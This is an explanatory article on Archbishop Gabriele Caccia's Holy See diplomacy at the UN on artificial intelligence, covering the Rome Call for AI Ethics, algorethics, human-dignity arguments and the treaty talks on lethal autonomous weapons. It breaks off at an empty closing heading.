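# Human dignity, algorethics and the Rome Call for AI Ethics in Archbishop Gabriele Caccia's UN diplomacy

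## Caccia, the Holy See and the UN debates on AI

Archbishop Gabriele Caccia, an Italian Catholic diplomat, represented the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, at the United Nations in New York from January 2020 to March 2026. During that time, the UN adopted its first resolution on artificial intelligence and set up two new bodies on the subject. In the UN debates on AI, Caccia argued that any technology should be judged by the standard of human dignity and that humans should make morally grave decisions. He also proposed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary 2020 statement of six principles, as a basis for international rules.

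### Posts and dates

Caccia joined the Vatican's diplomatic service in 1991, after studying theology and canon law. According to the Holy See Mission's *Pope Francis Appoints Archbishop Gabriele Giordano Caccia Permanent Observer* (2019), he spent two years in Tanzania and then worked in Rome at the Secretariat of State, the office that runs papal diplomacy. He became nuncio, or papal ambassador, to Lebanon in 2009 and to the Philippines in 2017. Pope Francis named him Permanent Observer, the head of the Holy See's mission to the UN, on 16 November 2019. He arrived in New York on 16 January 2020 (Holy See Mission, 2020).

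Pope Leo XIV appointed Caccia nuncio to the United States on 7 March 2026. The Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2026) describes him as Permanent Observer "until now", but he kept working at the UN for most of that month. In its March newsletter, the Holy See Mission (2026) recorded his farewell call on Secretary-General António Guterres on 23 March and his statement at the UN's commemoration of the victims of slavery on 25 March. He presented his credentials at the White House in early May, according to Voce Italiana (2026).

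Leo did not name Caccia's successor in New York until 25 July 2026, when he chose Archbishop Christophe-Zakhia El-Kassis, a Beirut-born diplomat who had been nuncio to the United Arab Emirates and Yemen. The Holy See Mission announced the choice in *Appointment of the Permanent Observer of the Holy See*. Statements the mission made between April and July 2026 are therefore neither Caccia's nor El-Kassis's.

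### What an observer State can and cannot do

The Holy See has been a Permanent Observer at the UN since 6 April 1964. It is distinct from Vatican City State, the small territory where it is based, and it is the Holy See that exchanges ambassadors with other governments. It could have sought full membership, but according to the Holy See Mission's *The Holy See Celebrates 54 Years as Permanent Observer*, it chose observer status mainly to stay neutral in particular political disputes.

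For forty years the Holy See took part in the General Assembly's sessions by invitation. On 1 July 2004 the Assembly set out the Holy See's rights in resolution 58/314, which the Holy See Mission reproduces in *The Status of the Holy See at the United Nations*. The Holy See may speak in the general debate and under any agenda item in plenary. It may also reply to other delegations' speeches and have its papers circulated as official UN documents without going through a member state. It may not vote or put forward candidates in the Assembly.

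In a United Nations (2004) note on how the resolution would work, the Secretary-General placed the Holy See on the list of speakers after the last member state. Its delegates cannot move to adjourn or close a debate. They can raise a point of order only on business that involves the Holy See, and they cannot appeal against the ruling. They can co-sponsor a draft resolution only if it mentions the Holy See, and they cannot be its sole sponsor. These limits are much tighter than those in the mission's own 2019 summary, which explicitly rules out only voting, initiating resolutions and fielding candidates.

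Under those rules Caccia could not co-sponsor a general resolution on AI on behalf of the Holy See. Nor could he prevent the Assembly from adopting a text by consensus by asking for a vote, as any member state can. He could speak late in the debate, place a document in the record and talk to delegations that do have votes. An observer in that position has to rely on persuasion and pay close attention to wording.

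The Holy See used the same method on a different subject at the Summit of the Future, the September 2024 UN meeting on reforming international cooperation. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's Secretary of State, spoke there on 23 September (Christian, 2024). In that speech, the Holy See took note of the pact that governments had just adopted and entered reservations on some of its terms (Holy See, 2024). It does not accept, for instance, that "reproductive rights" include abortion. The reservation left the pact unchanged but put on record that the Holy See had not agreed to that reading of the phrase. Its diplomats can cite that record when the phrase comes up again.

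Agreed language can also help an observer such as the Holy See, which has no vote, because asking governments to keep an existing commitment is easier to justify than asking them to make a new one. At a UN meeting on AI on 6 May 2025, the Holy See (2025) quoted the pact's commitment to responsible and ethical technology.

The bar on voting has one exception that could matter for AI. Under the Secretary-General's note, the Holy See has the same rights as other states, including a vote, at UN conferences open to "all States", meaning UN members plus members of its specialized agencies. If governments one day negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons at such a conference, the Holy See would take part as an equal. The General Assembly adopted its resolutions on AI under the stricter rules, which do not let the Holy See vote.

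### How the Holy See builds a statement

Holy See statements at the UN usually run to 300 to 400 words, or two to three minutes of speech. The one delivered on 7 May 2025 is typical (Holy See, 2025). The Holy See opened with "My Delegation welcomes" and granted that AI could be an extraordinary tool. It then raised two numbered concerns, referred to the Rome Call, appealed to the international community and closed with a thank-you. The statement does not use the word "I", and all three of its footnotes cite *Antiqua et Nova*, the January 2025 note on artificial and human intelligence by two Vatican departments.

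The Holy See's mission takes whatever Rome has most recently published, or is about to publish, to whichever UN meeting is open. Its *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* (2024), which a delegate read to the UN Disarmament Commission on 3 April 2024, has eight footnotes. All of them cite Pope Francis, and five cite his message for the World Day of Peace of 1 January 2024. The Holy See (2023) had announced the theme of that message to a UN forum on the culture of peace months before Francis issued it.

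The pattern hardly changed after Caccia left. On 19 June 2026, before El-Kassis was appointed, the Holy See (2026) spoke at a UN meeting on the scientific assessment of AI. The statement has the same structure as Caccia's, with a welcome, a papal quotation and a closing appeal to human dignity and the common good. Two of its three footnotes cite *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo's first encyclical, which was then five weeks old, and the third cites a General Assembly resolution.

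Before he took up the post, Caccia said the pope had given him the task of bringing the principles of Catholic social teaching into international debates (CatholicPhilly, *Pope names Archbishop Caccia as new envoy to United Nations*, 2019). The Holy See's UN mission listed other diplomats, lay attachés and more than forty outside expert advisers in its 2019 account of its staff, so few of these texts are probably the work of one person.

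The closest to an exception is the Holy See's *AI* (2024), an address Caccia gave on 21 February 2024 at an event the Holy See hosted at UN headquarters. It is two or three times the usual length and uses the first person singular ("I think for example", "I hope"). The length gave Caccia room to survey the field, from UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics to the European Union's AI Act, and to pose open questions, including whether AI can truly show uniquely human qualities. Yet much of the address summarizes what Pope Francis had said about technology, drawing on at least five papal texts.

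The statements are strong evidence of the Holy See's position but weak evidence of Caccia's private views. His role was to choose which Catholic teaching to bring to each meeting, and he may have shared even that choice with Rome.

### The UN's steps on AI, 2024 to 2026

When Caccia gave the February 2024 address, the General Assembly had never adopted a resolution on AI. He told his audience that the United States had introduced a draft and that talks on a digital compact were under way.

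The American draft became resolution 78/265 on 21 March 2024. The resolution, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote, promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems that also serve sustainable development (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). It is not binding, and China and 122 other countries co-sponsored it, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024).

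On 22 September 2024, at the Summit of the Future, the Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad programme for international cooperation. One of its annexes, the Global Digital Compact, covers digital technology and AI. In the compact, governments agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and begin a global dialogue on how to govern the technology, but left the design of both for later.

That design was not agreed until 26 August 2025, when the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, again without a vote. It provides for two bodies, neither of which makes law. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence. The Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN’s AI Modalities Resolution count* explains that the panel's forty experts serve in a personal capacity for three-year terms and must disclose conflicts of interest. In the Global Dialogue on AI Governance,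 governments, companies, academics and civil society discuss what to do.

A late draft of the resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), limited both bodies to the non-military domain. The UN debates AI in weapons elsewhere, in venues such as the Disarmament Commission and the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. This split explains why the Holy See's remarks on AI appear in separate forums. A delegation that wants to apply one idea of human dignity to AI in hospitals and on battlefields has to make its case at least twice, to different diplomats.

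Both bodies began their work as Caccia was leaving or after he had gone. The panel first met in New York on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and Leo gave Caccia his new post four days later. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July for two days, as Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) reported. Caccia's interventions as Permanent Observer thus date from when governments were still deciding what these bodies should be, before there were any findings to debate.

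### The statements on AI

The mission often publishes statements without the speaker's name, so it is not always clear who delivered them. Merlo (2023), in *Holy See at UN*, confirms that Caccia spoke in person at the forum of 31 August 2023. The UN's copy of the 7 May 2025 statement, Caccia (2025), *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Gabriele Caccia*, carries his name. The text of 6 May 2025 names no speaker, but Catholic coverage attributes it to him. It is less clear who delivered the Disarmament Commission statement on emerging technologies of 3 April 2024. The Holy See Mission's *Statements*, an index by date and title, lists it only as a "Holy See Statement", but puts Caccia's name beside a statement on nuclear weapons from the same day. Another member of the delegation may well have read out the one on emerging technologies.

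The index also lists statements by Caccia to the First Committee on conventional weapons in October 2022 and October 2023. Delegations often raise autonomous weapons under that heading, so more of his statements probably touch on AI than the main ones below.

| Date | Forum | Subject | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2023 | High-Level Forum on the Culture of Peace | Digital technology, education and peace | Caccia |
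| 21 February 2024 | Holy See side event at UN headquarters | AI, peace and human development | Caccia |
| 3 April 2024 | UN Disarmament Commission, Working Group II | Emerging technologies and weapons | Not named |
| 23 September 2024 | Summit of the Future | International cooperation, with a passage on regulating AI | Cardinal Parolin |
| 6 May 2025 | Special UN meeting on AI and the Sustainable Development Goals | Regulation and innovation | Not named; coverage credits Caccia |
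| 7 May 2025 | Multi-stakeholder forum on science, technology and innovation | Ethics of AI as a standard tool | Caccia |
| 19 June 2026 | Dialogue with the Scientific Panel's co-chairs | Scientific assessment of AI | Not named; after Caccia's departure |

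## The Rome Call for AI Ethics and the idea of algorethics

The *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, which Caccia commended to other diplomats in 2024 and 2025, is only a few pages long. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies bioethics, launched it in Rome on 28 February 2020 for companies, governments and universities of any faith or none. The document is therefore based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which it cites three times. It does not mention God or cite a pope.

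### Three areas and six principles

The Call has three parts: ethics, education and rights. Under "ethics", technology counts as true progress only if it includes everyone, aims at the good of humankind and of each person, and cares for the planet. Developers must therefore ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine and that nobody uses AI to exploit the vulnerable.

Education is mostly a matter for governments. The academy asked for school curricula that combine the humanities with science and technology. It also asked for lifelong learning for the elderly, and for them to still be able to get services offline during the shift to digital.

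In the part on rights, which comes closest to law, the academy wrote that legal regulation is indispensable "in some cases" and wanted new rules for technologies that put human rights at higher risk, such as facial recognition. It also proposed a "duty of explanation" so that people could learn the logic behind an automated decision and the purpose of the system that made it.

The Rome Call ends with six principles, each stated in a sentence or less. The right-hand column below gives their likely practical meaning, which the academy did not state.

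| Principle | The 2020 text, in brief | Likely meaning for developers and governments |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | AI systems must, in principle, be explainable | Developers can give reasons for a result; governments demand this of the systems they buy |
| Inclusion | Everyone's needs count, so that all can benefit | Developers test with people the system might overlook; governments keep an offline route open |
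| Responsibility | Those who design and deploy AI act responsibly and transparently | Companies name who answers for a system; governments decide who is liable for harm |
| Impartiality | No creating bias or acting on it | Developers check data and results; governments apply discrimination law to automated decisions |
| Reliability | Systems must be able to work reliably | Developers test before and after release; governments set testing standards |
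| Security and privacy | Systems work securely and respect users' privacy | Developers protect systems and data; governments enforce data protection |

The six principles do not include some of the most specific demands, such as the offline services and the rules for facial recognition.

The Call's wording has also shifted. Pope Francis set up the RenAIssance Foundation, a nonprofit based at the academy, in April 2021, and it now promotes the Call. On the foundation's *The call* page, AI systems must be "understandable to all". This is a much harder standard than the earlier "explainable" in principle, since an engineer may be able to explain a system that most users could never follow. "Responsibility" has become "accountability", and someone must always answer for what a machine does. Companies that signed in 2020 and 2025 could therefore reasonably disagree about what they had promised.

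### A hospital example

Suppose a hospital has 200 patients waiting for an operation and can treat 75 of them this month. It buys an algorithm to rank them.

Under the six principles, the hospital may not rely on a score that nobody can explain, skip patients whose records are on paper, or blame the computer when someone dies waiting. It also may not rank people lower for their religion or nationality, use software that fails at random, or leave medical files open to hackers. Following these principles would be better than relying on the seller's word.

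The principles leave other questions open. If the most accurate model is also the hardest to explain, the hospital has to decide how many extra wrong rankings it will accept to get a clearer one, and the words "in principle" do not settle that. Inclusion requires the hospital to consider the needs of all 200 patients, but 125 of them will have to wait whatever it does, and the principle does not specify which ones.

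The software company, the hospital and the surgeon share responsibility, but the Call has no rule for dividing it. The six principles also do not require a doctor to make the final decision. The academy wrote of "computer-aided" decisions, which suggests it expected a human to decide, but under the principles a hospital could let the software decide and name a manager to answer for the results. Four years later, Pope Francis (2024), in *Safeguarding human dignity in this new era of machines*, told the Call's newest signatories that decision-making "must always be left to the human person".

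Impartiality is harder to measure than it looks. Suppose the patients come from two districts of 100 people each, with 50 urgent patients in the first and 25 in the second. The designers can choose between two versions of the algorithm. Both find 80% of the urgent patients in each district, 60 people in all, and give the other 15 places to patients who could have waited.

- In version one, 10 of the 15 mistaken places go to the first district and 5 to the second. A high ranking is equally trustworthy in both districts: it is right 80% of the time. But a non-urgent patient from the first district is three times as likely to jump the queue (10 in 50, against 5 in 75).
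- In version two, 6 mistaken places go to the first district and 9 to the second. Non-urgent patients now have the same 12% chance everywhere. But a high ranking is right 87% of the time in the first district and only 69% in the second, so surgeons have less reason to trust it there.

Each version treats the districts equally by one measure and unequally by another. No version can be equal on every measure as long as the districts differ in their share of urgent patients and the algorithm makes mistakes of this kind. Designers instructed to avoid bias still have to decide which kind of inequality to accept.

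The Call also sets no threshold for reliability. The algorithm gets 60 of 75 places right, and whether that is good enough probably depends on how well the hospital's doctors would do without it. Privacy can even conflict with impartiality, because a hospital can't check for ethnic bias unless it knows its patients' ethnicity, which a cautious privacy officer would prefer not to collect.

The largest gap is that the ranking's purpose is undefined. "Urgent" could mean the sickest patients, those who would gain the most years of life, or those who have waited longest. The academy asked for both the good of humankind and the good of every human being, with attention to the most vulnerable. With only 75 places, these aims conflict. Operating on the patients with the most years to gain may do the most good overall, but it may also mean passing over the frailest.

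### Where "algorethics" comes from and what it adds

Somebody has to choose that aim before the software ranks anyone. "Algorethics" is a name for making such choices deliberately and early.

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches the ethics of technology at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome, coined the word "algorethics" in 2018. According to the RenAIssance Foundation (2023), where he is scientific director, he first used it in his book *Oracles*, whose subtitle contrasts it with "algocracy", or rule by algorithms. Benanti later explained in *AI Ethics*, a report by the UN's food agency (FAO) on a signing ceremony for religious leaders, that algorithms work on numerical values while ethics deals with moral ones, so people need a language that translates moral values into something a machine can compute. For the hospital, that would mean putting a number on how much a year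 of life counts against a month of waiting.

Francis first used the word "algor-ethics" on 14 November 2019, in an address to a congress on the dignity of children in the digital world. He defined it more fully on the day of the Call's launch, in an address read out for him by Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then the academy's president. In *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly of the Pontifical Academy* (Pope Francis, 2020), he described it as a new discipline for reviewing how people bring technology into their relationships. He also called it a bridge for bringing the principles of Catholic social teaching into digital technology. He listed these as the dignity of the person, justice, subsidiarity (leaving decisions to the smallest group able to make them) and solidarity. Of these, the Call's six principles name only dignity, in the line on impartiality.

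The main thing algorethics adds to a list of principles is timing. The Call equates an "algor-ethical" vision with "ethics by design", which starts when development starts. A hospital can check a finished product against six principles, but by then the company has chosen what the software should predict and which records to train it on, and changing either may mean starting again. If the hospital followed ethics by design, its doctors, patients and programmers would first debate what "urgent" means, then choose one of the two versions knowing what they were giving up. This improves the procedure by getting the right people to face the question in time, but they still have to find the answer.

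The word's meaning also shifts. A few lines after the passage on design, the academy defined "algor-ethics" as "the ethical use of AI" according to the six principles, which makes it little more than a label for the list. Francis meant something more demanding. In the same 2020 address he warned against simply trusting "the moral sense of researchers and developers" and asked for "intermediate social bodies" to represent users and educators, but the Call did not create any.

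### Who has used the word at the UN

On 12 November 2021, Cardinal Parolin told the General Conference of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, that AI should serve every person and should not aim merely at maximum profit or at gradually replacing workers. He argued that this would be possible only if developers applied an algorethics from the start (RenAIssance Foundation, 2021).

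Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, used the word algorethics in the General Assembly on 20 September 2023, explaining it as "giving ethics to algorithms". She was presenting AI as a theme of Italy's coming presidency of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, and called for "global governance mechanisms" to keep technology within ethical limits. The accounts of Meloni's and Parolin's use of the word both come from the RenAIssance Foundation, which has an interest in showing that it is catching on. The foundation quotes Meloni's use directly but paraphrases Parolin's.

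Caccia seems not to have adopted the word "algorethics". It is missing from his main UN statements on AI, although it could still appear in others. The nearest thing is the Holy See Mission's *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2022), which expresses the idea without the word. The Holy See made this statement on 3 October 2022 to the General Assembly's Third Committee, which deals with social and human rights questions. Its footnotes cite both of the addresses in which Francis had spoken of algor-ethics. It takes a passage on child abuse across borders from the 2019 address and the point that technologies are not neutral from the 2020 address, though the mission softened this to "not always neutral". It also notes that designing these technologies has ethical implications.

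Leaving out the word "algorethics" may have been sensible. The statement was an argument for a treaty on cybercrime, and a delegate with three minutes to speak gains little from a term that most listeners would need explained. Benanti reached the UN more directly, by joining the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI in October 2023.

### Who has signed, and what signing involves

The first five signatories, in February 2020, were Paglia, Microsoft's president Brad Smith, IBM's executive vice president John Kelly III, FAO's director-general Qu Dongyu and Paola Pisano, Italy's minister for innovation. David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament, attended, but the RenAIssance Foundation's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022), which reproduces the original press release, does not list him as a signatory.

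*Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics*, from the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab, describes an October 2022 summit for universities that IBM helped organize. Jewish and Muslim leaders joined the Rome Call in January 2023. In an address that month, Francis called the growing number of signatories a significant step (Vatican, 2023). The network company Cisco signed in April 2024. Light of Truth reported that Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, signed for the Church of England on 30 April.

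The largest ceremony took place in Hiroshima on 10 July 2024. The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) counts eleven world religions and sixteen new signatories, among them Buddhist, Hindu, Zoroastrian and Bahá'í leaders. The press office reasoned that the Call now represents most people on the planet, since 85% of people identify with a religion. This overstates the Call's reach, because a leader's signature does not show that believers agree with the text or have heard of it.

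The chipmaker Qualcomm joined in June 2025 and the software company Salesforce in October. The RenAIssance Foundation had announced no further company on its home page by mid-November 2026, though smaller civil-society groups were still joining in January. Its announcements give no total number of signatories. The foundation lists individual supporters separately from organizations, and its *Endorsers* page names nineteen individuals, mostly academics. The foundation does not name OpenAI, Google or Anthropic as signatories, so the Call has limited reach among the developers of the most powerful models.

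The RenAIssance Foundation's *Join Us* page lists the conditions for signing the Call. An organization must not have policies incompatible with the principles. After signing, it must make concrete commitments to apply them, promote the Call among its partners and report on what it does. In return, it joins a network and is mentioned on the website. The page sets no deadline for the reports and mentions no audit, penalty or procedure for removing a signatory that breaks its commitments.

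### The critics and the promoters

Scholars argued against this kind of document before the Call existed. In 2019 the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued, in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, that such lists of principles borrow from medical ethics but lack what makes it work. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a long professional tradition, tested ways of putting principles into practice, and courts and licensing boards to answer to. AI developers had little or none of this. In the hospital example, no licensing board could punish the engineer for a reckless choice about the training data, as it could a reckless surgeon.

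Luke Munn was harsher in *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022), calling AI principles meaningless because their key terms are contested, isolated because industry and universities mostly ignore ethics, and toothless because nothing happens to those who break them. The two versions of the ranking algorithm support the first complaint, and the signing conditions support the third. The second applies less to the Call, which devotes one of its three areas to education.

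More recent doubts have come from inside the Vatican. In September 2025 Pope Leo told the Pontifical Academy of Theology that "an exclusively ethical approach" to AI is not enough and that ethics needs an account of what a human being is. Bishop Antonio Staglianò, who heads the academy, went further on 18 May 2026, predicting that technology companies in pursuit of profit would twist any ethical code for AI or get around it "as they please" (Catholic News Service, *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough*, 2026). His remedy was to change the human heart, though that would be even harder to enforce than a code. Neither man named the Rome Call, but their objections apply to it.

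Companies also gain from signing, because they can associate themselves with the pope in return for promises that no outsider checks. They can have commercial or scientific ties to the Vatican as well. Catholic News Agency reported that in the week of the launch, the Holy See's own children's hospital announced a project with IBM to build a medical database using AI. Nothing suggests that the project was improper, but it meant that the Vatican was working with a company whose conduct it was also endorsing.

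The Call's promoters have answered some of this criticism. Paglia told the press in 2020 that signing was "a starting point" and would place demands on how companies develop and distribute products. His successor, Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, responded to the charge of vagueness when Salesforce joined. In the RenAIssance Foundation's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025), he insisted that the Call was meant to translate ethics into practice and that large companies have the resources to do it. By May 2026, in the RenAIssance Foundation's *Archbishop Pegoraro* (2026), he was claiming that current debates gave the Call "very strong confirmation".

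IBM has offered the most concrete reply. On the Call's first anniversary, IBM's research director, Dario Gil, told FAO about the company's central governance framework, risk assessments and open-source tools for AI ethics. Mittelstadt had found this sort of thing missing, but this is IBM's own account, and it does not show that the Call changed what the company did. Better evidence would be a product that a signatory changed or dropped because of its promise, but the announcements of new signatories do not mention one.

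The critics are right about enforcement under the Call as it stands. Their argument is weaker if they treat the Call as a plea for companies to regulate themselves, because the academy asked for legal regulation in the text that Microsoft and IBM signed.

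## Human dignity and the primacy of human judgment

At the UN, Caccia went further than the Rome Call's six principles by arguing that people must make life-and-death decisions themselves. He based this rule on human dignity, which Catholic teaching describes as the worth every person has simply by being human and cannot lose.

Caccia seems never to have laid out the whole argument in one place. His statements and the Vatican texts behind them suggest four steps:

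1. Every person has the same inherent worth.
2. A technology is ethically sound to the extent that it respects that worth.
3. Moral judgment requires a conscience and the ability to answer for what one has done, and machines have neither.
4. Morally grave decisions must therefore stay with people.

### Dignity as a test of technology

At the end of his February 2024 address, according to the Holy See's text, Caccia calls dignity "the key criterion in evaluating emerging technologies". He adds that such technologies will be sound to the extent that they help people respect that dignity and "increase its expression at every level of human life".

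The wording comes from Pope Francis (2023), who offered it as advice to a gathering of engineers, philosophers and church officials eleven months earlier, in *Audience with participants in the “Minerva Dialogues” meeting*. Caccia's own contribution was to present this advice as a rule for diplomats, changing "I encourage you" to "we should". He left out the attribution. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) includes the same sentence, with credit to Francis.

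"To the extent" makes the test a matter of degree, and Caccia's remarks on education show how it might work. In August 2023 he told the UN forum on the culture of peace that digital technology could help teach the values of peace, but warned that relying on it too much "risks commodifying education" by reducing it to a way of passing on technical knowledge (the Holy See published the text). He wanted young people to learn through dialogue and encounter with parents, teachers and religious communities. By this standard, a program that drills pupils in fractions while the teacher helps those who are stuck would do well, while one that replaced the teacher would do badly even if test scores rose. Neither program makes a grave decision about anyone, so the dignity test applies far more widely than the rule about human judgment.

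Seven weeks after the February address, the doctrine office published the Vatican's *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), a declaration on human dignity. Its officials had decided to draft one in 2019, partly because of "the ambivalent ways in which the concept is understood today". As the National Catholic Register's *‘Dignitas Infinita’ and the Roots of Human Dignity* explains, they distinguished four senses of the word:

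- Ontological dignity is the worth people have because they exist. Nobody can lose it.
- Moral dignity depends on how people use their freedom. A torturer damages his own.
- Social dignity depends on living conditions. A family without clean water lacks it.
- Existential dignity is a person's sense that their own life is worth living, which illness or addiction can destroy.

These distinctions resolve an oddity in Caccia's test. If nobody can lose ontological dignity, no machine can take it away, even through the most intrusive surveillance. But the people who run a machine can treat others as if they lacked it, or worsen their living conditions. That is probably why Francis spoke of respecting dignity and increasing its "expression", not of increasing dignity itself.

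The doctrine office also holds that people can recognize this dignity by reason alone, though faith deepens their understanding of it. Caccia needed that claim at the UN, where many of the governments he addressed do not accept that God made human beings in his image.

### Why judgment belongs to people

The third step comes mostly from *Antiqua et Nova*. The Vatican argued that human intelligence belongs to the whole person and grows out of a body, emotions, relationships and a life history. When engineers call a machine intelligent, they mean that it produces suitable answers, however it arrives at them. The note therefore says AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think". Only a human being is a moral agent, someone who acts freely, listens to conscience and accepts the consequences.

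The same note says that a person's worth does not depend on skill, citing an unborn child and an unconscious patient as examples. A machine would therefore not gain dignity by outperforming every human. But dignity doesn't qualify anyone to judge, since the unconscious patient has full dignity and can't decide anything, so the case for human judgment has to rest on conscience and responsibility.

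Pope Leo developed that case in *Magnifica Humanitas*, which came too late for Caccia to use at the UN. The encyclical is dated 15 May 2026, and the Vatican published it on 25 May, according to Opus Dei's *"Magnifica Humanitas," Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical* (2026). Leo wrote that "moral judgment cannot be reduced to calculation", because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and "the recognition of the other as a person". He concluded that nobody may entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. Catholic World Report quotes these passages in *Apostolic nuncio calls for 'moral voice' in AI development* (2026).

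The lack of a conscience does not by itself disqualify a machine from deciding, since people accept that traffic lights decide who waits. Leo's phrase about recognition supplies the missing premise that people facing a grave decision are owed recognition by another person, which software cannot give. Someone could accept the first three steps of the argument but reject this premise, and so reasonably reject the conclusion.

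These texts contain two different claims. The first is that machines judge badly. In *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican wrote that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment, which leaves open the possibility that it could later. The second is that machines should not decide even if they judged well. The note quotes Francis: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

If a machine reached the same verdict as a panel of wise judges in a million test cases, that would be strong evidence against the first claim, at least for similar cases. It would not be evidence against the second, because the machine still could not recognize anyone as a person or answer for a mistake. The second claim needs a moral argument, and no test result can settle it.

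### Weapons

The argument is most concrete on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Holy See made at least four statements on them at the UN in 2025. Caccia certainly gave two of these, both in October.

The first of the four came on 22 May, in remarks on protecting civilians in war. The Holy See (2025) supported a treaty banning these weapons by 2026 and called human control over life and death "a moral responsibility" as well as a matter of legal accountability. The mission's text does not include the speaker's name.

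On 25 September the Holy See (2025) asked the Security Council for an immediate moratorium, to be followed by a treaty. This text also doesn't name the speaker, who may have been Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Vatican's foreign minister. The Holy See made both of the claims above. It objected that the weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgment, a point about what machines can do. It also said that technology that replaces human judgment over life and death crosses "inviolable boundaries", an objection that would hold however much the machines improved. It warned, too, that putting AI into nuclear command and control adds unknown risks to deterrence.

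Caccia spoke under his own name on 17 October, in the general debate of the General Assembly's First Committee. He said that autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control "transgress every legal, security, humanitarian and, above all ...". He urged governments to support Secretary-General Guterres's call for a binding ban by 2026.

In a second First Committee statement, on conventional weapons, he said that "decisions over life and death must not be surrendered to machines". He also asked governments to stop making or using autonomous weapons until a treaty was ready. According to LiCAS News' *Holy See*, a reposted Vatican News report, he condemned landmines in the same speech because anyone can set one off by accident. Landmines are a good comparison because they also kill without anybody choosing the victim, and most governments have already banned them.

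These statements rely heavily on the term "meaningful human control", which international law does not yet define. An officer could approve 180 strikes in an hour, all proposed by software. The officer would have made every decision, but with twenty seconds for each, could do little more than trust the software. A treaty that required only human approval would allow this. If the purpose of human control is to have a person weigh each killing in conscience, the treaty would also have to guarantee the officer enough time and information, and real freedom to refuse.

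### The treaty talks

Governments have been negotiating on these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Holy See is a party to that convention, so it has more formal power there than in the General Assembly. In March, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters that the talks work by consensus among 128 states and aimed for a non-binding text. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December 2025 draft, provisionally describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

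Support for a treaty grew during 2026. WILPF, a women's peace organization, reported that over 40 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft when the March session opened, and over 70 by the end of the week, after a group of African states joined them. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a ban, counted 66 of the convention's 128 parties among the supporters, but consensus requires that no party object.

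On 4 September the expert group adopted its final report by consensus. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, the group had agreed on the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Governments had agreed on much of what a text might contain, but not on whether it would be binding.

That choice passed to the convention's Review Conference, which the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will listed for 16 to 20 November. The conference had the power to open negotiations on a binding protocol, but governments would then have had only six weeks to finish a treaty by the end of the year. The chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, had already told Le Poidevin in March that Guterres's 2026 deadline would realistically be missed. He also saw a risk that some countries would pursue a breakaway treaty if the convention's members could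 not agree. Without the main military powers, such a treaty would bind few of the countries most likely to build these weapons.

### Caccia's talks in the United States

Caccia has continued to make this argument as papal ambassador in Washington. On 3 June 2026 he told more than 400 officials, executives and academics at an AI awards dinner that dignity and the common good must guide AI "from the beginning, at every stage", and that its future "cannot be guided by one field alone" (Decode39's *The Algorithm and Humanism*). On 15 October he opened an interfaith forum in Salt Lake City. According to Kathpress' *USA* (in German), he argued there that people cannot learn what is good from innovation alone. He also admitted that religious communities do not have a technical solution for every problem.

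Caccia made his most interesting remarks at Georgetown University on 9 September, in a panel discussion on Leo's encyclical. If a machine decides on life and death, he asked, "who is accountable?" He was speaking more freely than at the UN, so the remarks are better evidence of his personal concerns. Without claiming to have the solution, he presented the encyclical as a set of questions "that we have to tackle together", according to the Catholic Standard's *At Georgetown University dialogue, future of artificial intelligence*.

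The philosopher Robert Sparrow had raised the same difficulty in *Killer Robots* (2007). The programmer could not foresee the particular strike, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing the machine would be pointless, so it seems unfair to blame anyone.

The Vatican has already partly answered Caccia's question in *Antiqua et Nova*, which says that people who use AI and follow its results are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated". On that view, the commander who launched the weapon is accountable, though investigators may struggle to trace who did what. A government could make commanders legally liable for every death their autonomous weapons cause. That would answer the question, but Leo would still forbid the weapons. Accountability is therefore a good reason to keep people in charge, but it can't justify the whole ban.

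### Is dignity too vague?

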